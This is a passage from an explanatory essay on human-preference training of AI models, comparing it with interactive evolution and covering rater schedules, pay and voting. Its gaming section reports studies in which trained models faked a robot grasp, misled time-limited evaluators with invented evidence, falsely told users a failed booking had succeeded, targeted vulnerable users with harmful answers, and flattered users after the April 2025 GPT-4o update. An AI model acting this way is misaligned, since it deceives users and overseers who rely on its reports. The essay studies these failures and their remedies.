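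Workers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained without the weekly data. But the newer models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test with two data sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from the first stage, and the other had about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. The policy trained on the mixture did clearly better. This supports having people compare better replies as the model improves, but it does not show that a week is the right interval, because no run tried daily or monthly updates. Two-thirds of the mixture also came from before the weekly updates started.

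Because training on preferences makes a model's replies more alike, Bai and colleagues often had several versions of the model answering at once, including versions from earlier rounds. They thought this might make the data more varied, and it also let them compare the versions. Keeping earlier versions in use resembles an evolutionary search that keeps some older candidates alongside the new ones.

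About 20 crowdworkers supplied some 80% of the project's data. The researchers assessed these workers mainly on the quality and variety of their writing, not on whether they chose the right replies. In a later check, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

The reward models had also learned from a much larger crowd. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train their models, the reward models were trained first on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia that used the communities' votes as preferences. These votes, like those in Electric Sheep, reflect the taste of people who choose to vote.

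### Larger batches for Llama

Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in weekly batches. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the chat model's answers change as it improves, and a reward model that has not been trained on the new answers can quickly lose accuracy. Meta therefore gathered comparisons of answers from the latest chat models before each new round of training.

The scale was much larger than in the earlier projects. *IterAlign* (2024), a paper on another training method, reports a total of over a million human annotations. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection. If all the annotations were comparisons, that is an average of more than 70,000 per stage.

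Meta used old data alongside fresh data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Llama 2 started with 1.5 million comparisons from public data sets and kept them in the mixture throughout. If Meta's own comparisons numbered a million, the public ones would have made up 60% of the mixture at the end. Old comparisons can teach a reward model what people like in general, even if they contain few answers like the latest ones from the model being trained.

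For the next generation of models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds, each with new human comparisons. Each pair of answers came from two different models. As the models improved, Meta asked raters to use more complex prompts in areas where the models were still weak. Raters could also edit the answer they preferred, or tell the model how to improve it. Like the hand-designed sheep, an edit can introduce something the search has not produced, which choosing between existing answers cannot do.

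Meta trained its reward model on all the comparisons, including old ones, but used only the latest batches to train the chat model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts a language model to favour the answers people chose, without needing a reward model to score them. Using recent comparisons fits what Hu and colleagues found with simulated robots, where questions about recent behaviour helped the policy most, but Meta's choice was not a test of the idea.

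### Current practice

By 2026, developers routinely bought comparisons on a set schedule. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data company delivers a batch every week for six weeks. The first weeks are for clarifying the instructions and calibrating the raters, and the developer can expect to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. A small contract costs about $500,000.

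Schedules that ask most questions early have a drawback, because most of the answers would come during the calibration period, when people are still working out what the instructions mean.

The labour market also limits how far rating schedules can adapt during training. Lambert writes that data companies plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, and that developers cannot always postpone data collection when they find it would be more useful later. Jin and Sendhoff's rule, which increases the number of true evaluations when prediction errors grow, works well when a computer can run another simulation at once. It would be harder to follow if extra raters were not available until the next month. A developer could reserve some of the budget for unplanned questions, but would then pay for people who might have little to do.

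Developers no longer need a person for every comparison. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the answers and rank correct ones above incorrect ones. For a request such as a poem in which every sentence starts with G, a developer can generate one answer with the rule in the prompt and one without it, then treat the first as better. Many new teams replace human comparisons entirely with ready-made reward models or AI judges. According to Lambert, people's other main role today is to write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

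The leading laboratories keep largely secret how they divide this work between people and AI. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders therefore cannot compare current schedules as they can those of 2019 or 2022. They also cannot tell from the published rounds for Llama 3 how often other companies ask people now, or which questions those companies have handed over to AI judges.

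Companies also collect preferences from their users. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and other services have buttons for marking an answer as good or bad. Companies may use these preferences for training or only to compare models. OpenAI used such ratings in training a GPT-4o update that it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request, and their developers train on the ones users select.

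Like users of SBART, Midjourney's users choose a picture because they want it. Their choices also change a model that serves everyone, as votes do in Electric Sheep. Someone who picks a garish picture for a joke birthday card gives the same signal as someone who likes garish pictures.

### A training cycle and a generation

The weekly cycle of Bai and colleagues is the easiest to set beside interactive evolution, because they described both the schedule and the people.

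| | SBART | Electric Sheep in 2003 | Bai and colleagues, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New candidates appear | After each round of choices | About every five minutes | From a new policy about once a week |
| Size of a round | 20 images | No rounds; about 30 sheep alive at a time | About 4,400 comparisons, or 8,800 replies |
| Candidates seen together | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Who judges the next ones | The same user | Anyone who is watching and votes | Mostly the same group of workers |

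If the 20 most productive workers still supplied 80% of the data in this stage, each made about 176 comparisons a week. That is close to the 200 judgements in a short session of interactive evolution, although each comparison took more work because the workers had to write messages and read two replies. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. But over the whole project, each of these workers would have made about 6,500 comparisons at the same share, or 16 times Takagi's upper limit for a session.

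Bai and colleagues found smaller differences between the early models than an earlier study had. They suggested that workers' standards might have changed after weeks of talking to better models, although the workers themselves and the way the models generated text had also changed. Comparisons avoid drifting scores, but people may still notice different things once they are used to better answers.

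Workers could see one effect of a choice immediately, because the conversation continued from the reply they had picked. The effect on the model was much harder to see, because one worker's 176 comparisons made up less than 0.2% of the helpfulness data and would hardly affect the next week's model. Unlike a user of SBART, a crowdworker therefore had little chance to notice and undo an earlier mistake.

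Some mistakes were common to many workers. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. Asking the same people again the next week would probably have produced more votes for such replies.

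## Gaming: experiments and reported incidents

Ratings can go wrong even when nobody is tired or confused. Training may unintentionally produce behaviour that gets good ratings without deserving them. Raters may also serve their own interests, by rushing to earn more or by exaggerating to pull a model towards their own views. The two problems need different remedies, because the first can occur even when raters are careful and honest.

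### A robot hand that seemed to hold an object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes training a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, with raters judging video clips of its behavior. The policy learned to hold the hand in front of the object without gripping it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

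A flat picture gives few clues about depth, so the raters were not at fault. Once someone noticed that the hand was empty, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make distances easier to judge. The change was simple, and OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem.

### Evaluators with three to ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in written answers. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could measure separately how often the model was right and how often people believed it.

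They trained models of about seven billion parameters with three rewards. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

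Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
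| Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it solved cannot explain the rise. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

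Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. The evaluators kept trying after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after its training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The effect also came from most evaluators rather than a few gullible people, with between 71% and 90% making more errors after the training, depending on the reward. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

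The paper presents this as a result of ordinary training practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the code for the question task cut the passages to 482 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of the average length. By an AI model's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could not have distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

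Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

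Wen and colleagues replied in the online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

The critics repeated only one of the three settings and did not rerun the study with people. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training therefore stands, but it is poor evidence of how often normal training has this effect. The programming result is less affected. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may itself have favoured dense code.

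This dispute suggests that the effect occurs when the reward depends on something the rater cannot see and the policy has no way to earn it honestly, because training can then improve only how answers look. Before collecting any ratings, a developer can look for such cases by checking whether the rater and the model both have the information needed for a correct answer.

### Training on users' thumbs

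Paid raters usually know nothing about the person who wrote a prompt, and the model knows nothing about them. Users are different, because a conversation reveals a good deal about the person who will press the thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on such feedback might do. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the previous experiment.)

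One experiment repeatedly trained a safety-trained model with eight billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users asked for emotional support, help booking a ticket, advice about a risky choice, or an opinion on politics. In the booking task, the tool failed, but users could not see this and tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned an error. After a few rounds of training, the model often reported that the booking had succeeded. In the emotional support task, it came to encourage harmful behaviour that the simulated users wanted it to approve of.

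In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, so it is not very surprising that training produced them. In a further experiment on emotional support, only some users were exploitable. Even when these users were 2% of the population, the model learned to give them harmful answers while treating everyone else properly.

An example with invented numbers shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose 98% of users give a thumbs-up to a good answer 80% of the time and to a harmful one 10% of the time. The other 2% give a thumbs-up to the good answer 30% of the time and to the harmful one 90% of the time.

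- Good answers for everyone earn approval in 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 79.0% of conversations.
- Harmful answers for everyone earn it in 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6%.
- Good answers for most users and harmful ones for the 2% earn it in 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2%.

The last policy has the highest reward. A developer who looked only at the total would see approval rise by 1.2 points and might take this for a small improvement.

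Two remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It also improved the model's scores on standard tests, which made the remaining problem harder to detect. They then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the trained model stopped reporting false successes and began to discourage users from booking.

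The simulated feedback came from AI models prompted to behave like users, and some of the situations were deliberately unrealistic. The experiment shows that such targeting is possible if a few real users respond this way, but it does not measure how many do. The main experiments in both 2024 studies also used models far weaker than those of 2026.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

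OpenAI published two accounts of the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed it to too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. The update also introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

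Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite the experts' vague doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

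By Sunday 27 April, it was clear the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when user tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up rating that the new reward used. In terms of the earlier calculations, the raters who checked the result shared the errors of the raters who had trained it. The experts instead judged whether the model behaved as its designers intended.

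OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the thumbs data but keeps the rest of the update. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The incident is good evidence that users can approve of a model its developer considers faulty, but weaker evidence that their ratings caused the fault.

### How much do people reward agreement?

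Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. This depends on whether agreeing answers receive higher rewards than correcting ones, and on how often the original model agrees. Suppose the original model agrees 10% of the time, agreeing answers receive 0.2 more reward than correcting ones, and the penalty for moving away from the original model has a strength of 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or 7.4, and the model agrees 45% of the time. If the original model never agreed, the trained model would not either.

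Shapira and colleagues tested how common this is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the rest.

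*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined people's choices directly, because reward models may not reflect them accurately. An AI model graded how far each answer agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. People chose the answer that agreed more with the user somewhat more often than the one that agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in data from Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a data set from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

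Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was often right. When users made unfounded moral claims or claims about other people, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 among the crowdworkers and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether people prefer flattery therefore depends on who they are, what they are rating and what the developer has asked them to do.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people who share a misconception will favour answers that repeat it. They did not test this. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the idea, but the difference on the same kind of claim was much smaller for Anthropic's crowdworkers, who also rated replies in their own conversations.

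Information about the user also affects a model's answers after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. Their tests did not involve training on feedback, but the result supports the concern of Williams and colleagues that information about a person helps a model please that person.

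*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, most often because the model endorsed what the user already believed. Conversations with the potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions also received thumbs-ups at an above-average rate, so training on these ratings without correction would reward some of those conversations.

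### Can a bred design fool its breeder?

Interactive evolution also favours whatever pleases the rater, and it adapts to one person from the first round. This is harmless when someone breeds a picture for their own wall, because the picture only has to look good to them.

Users of interactive evolution are the final judges of whether they like a candidate, but in many practical uses they can like one that does not work. A hearing-aid setting can sound pleasant in a quiet clinic and be useless in a noisy restaurant. A floor plan can look elegant and have a kitchen that gets no sun. A witness who evolves a face from memory may be fully satisfied with a picture that does not resemble the suspect.

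The robot hand's trick could also have arisen in an evolutionary search. Suppose that 5% of the hands in a population grasp the object and another 15% only appear to from the camera's position. A rater who cannot tell them apart will choose a fake three times out of four on average, and the next generation will inherit the trick. This search uses no reward model, so removing the reward model from preference-based training would not by itself prevent this kind of gaming.

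Interactive evolution has some protection against gaming. A session covers only a few hundred candidates, so the search has little chance to find rare ways of looking good. By contrast, a policy can try millions of actions against a reward model, which adds the over-optimisation described earlier to any weakness in the raters. In interactive evolution, engineers can also have a program calculate properties a person cannot see, such as strength or cost, and leave only matters of taste to the user.

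The person who rates hearing aid settings also uses the result, so if the hearing aid fails in a restaurant, they find out that evening and can go back for another session. A contractor who approves a false statement while rating an AI system will probably never find out that it was false.

### Raters who answer for themselves

Hired raters have a motive to save effort if a careless answer earns nearly as much as a careful one. This was the case in the study by Wen and colleagues. Evaluators of the question task were paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so tossing a coin would have earned $2.25 on average. In the first setting, evaluators judged 57% of the original model's answers correctly, which earns an average of $2.36, only 11 cents more than the coin for up to three minutes of reading. After the model was trained, they judged only 41.5% correctly, which earns less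 than tossing a coin.

These evaluators used all their time anyway, so a weak incentive does not always lead to rushing. But they were a small, selected group in a research project. Ziegler and colleagues found that raters favoured summaries that were quick to check. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI hired a few contractors on flat pay instead of using crowdworkers for its later work on summaries, to ensure high-quality data. Flat pay removes the reward for speed but does not reward care, so the developer still has to check the work.

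A rater can also save time by pasting both answers into a chatbot and copying its choice. This is harder to spot than random clicking because the rater's choices will be sensible and consistent. If three raters each make independent mistakes 20% of the time, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If all three copy the same chatbot, and it is wrong 20% of the time, their majority is also wrong 20% of the time. They would always agree, so a developer who measured quality by agreement would rank them above honest raters.

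Bonuses can make matters worse by rewarding people for overstating their confidence. For a fully confident judgement about a program, Wen and colleagues paid $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. They paid $2 to anyone who was unsure, so a person with no idea would average $5 by claiming to be certain. They wanted to discourage unsure answers and warned that the stated confidence is therefore not a true probability.

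Statisticians have payment rules that make honesty the best policy. One is to pay

$9 × (1 − (1 − q)²),

where q is the probability that the rater gave to the answer that turned out to be right. Someone who is 75% sure expects $7.31 for reporting 75%, and $6.75 for reporting either 50% or 100%. The rule has two costs. It pays $6.75 to a person who knows nothing and reports 50%, and it works only when the developer can find out the right answer. For a matter of taste, there is none.

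Developers could instead pay raters for agreeing with each other, but this penalises raters who honestly report a minority preference. A rater who prefers answer B and expects 70% of the others to prefer A will earn the bonus more than twice as often by choosing A.

### Voting to move the model

Some raters care more about what the model will do than about the pay. Williams and colleagues mention users who may deliberately reward harmful behaviour. They also warn that users could train a model, on purpose or by accident, to behave badly only with people who share their profile.

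A small organised group can have a large effect if everyone else is divided. Suppose that 90 raters split evenly between two styles of answer, and ten others always vote for the first style. The first style then wins 55% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it ln(55/45), or 0.20, higher. With a penalty of 0.1, a policy that started out using both styles equally would end up using the first one 88% of the time. The ten may be voting honestly, but any who have little or no preference gain influence by voting as a bloc.

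A developer can weaken raters' motive to exaggerate by changing how it combines their ratings. Suppose five people rate how cautious a model should be on a scale of 0 to 100, and they want 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. If they all answer honestly, the average and the median (the middle answer) are both 50. If the person who wants 60 answers 100 instead, the average rises to 58, close to what they want, but the median stays at 50. They could move the median only by answering below 50, which would take it further from 60.

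The median achieves this by ignoring how far the other answers are from the middle. If three people want 50 without caring much, and two want 90 because a mistake could endanger them, the median is 50. The median also requires a single scale, but people disagree about answers in many ways at once. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that the problem has no general solution. If any of three or more options can win and people may rank them in any order, every voting rule that does not rely on chance sometimes rewards a false vote, unless one person decides everything.

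When one person decides everything, they have no reason to lie. A lone user of SBART gets a worse picture by rushing, or one they don't want by misreporting their taste. The user isn't paid per click and has no other voters to outweigh.

When votes are pooled, people again have a motive to misreport their preferences. Electric Sheep has one flock for all its viewers, so a person who loves red sheep could vote against good blue ones to leave more room for red. International Interactive Genetic Art used visitors' average ratings to choose what to breed, so a visitor would have gained influence by giving extreme scores. Picbreeder reduced the conflict by letting people branch off and breed what they liked. A company that trains one model for everyone cannot do that, but it could let users choose between several styles, so that fewer decisions depend on a common vote.

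### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing raters what they need to see has worked at least once, when white lines were added to the robot's scene. The equivalent in the booking task would be to show raters whether the tool had succeeded. This approach addresses the cause of the problem, but the developer has to know what is hidden from raters.

More time should help raters when they have the information they need but it takes long to read. The passages in the question task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so a person would have to read over 1,200 words a minute to finish one in three minutes. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so people can evidently do the task. But Wen and colleagues did not compare different time limits, so their results don't show how much an extra ten minutes would have helped.

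Expertise gave limited protection against gaming. The evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, but training the AI system still made them less accurate. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that did not show up in the user trial, though not clearly enough to stop the release. Experts may be most useful when they judge against a written standard and have the authority to delay a launch.

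Assistance from AI has had mixed results. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have tried having models criticise answers, write tests or debate each other, but have rarely tested these methods on errors that training has made convincing. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than chance on their own model. The filter in the booking task only changed the form of the misbehaviour.

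AI judges can favour agreement too much, as people do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 3.0 percentage points more often than a model whose judges' instructions played those values down. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement. The method needs a reliable way to detect this agreement, and they have not tested the penalty's effect on the model's other abilities.

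Raters could also judge an answer after seeing how it turned out. For example, a traveller who gave a thumbs-up for a faulty booking would take it back on discovering the problem at the airport. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight, which would avoid the wait. But hindsight helps only people who discover the mistake. In the Claude conversations, some users who had sent messages drafted by the model regretted it immediately, but most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs continued to hold them.

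Hidden checks work better against careless raters than against misleading models. A developer mixes in questions with known answers and sees who gets them right. If a batch contains ten checks with two options each and the pass mark is eight, someone who guesses will pass 5% of the time, and a careful rater who is right 90% of the time will pass 93% of the time. The developer loses 7% of the careful raters and pays for ten answers it already had. A rater who uses a good chatbot will pass, and so will one who answers the obvious questions honestly and misreports only on the issue they care about.
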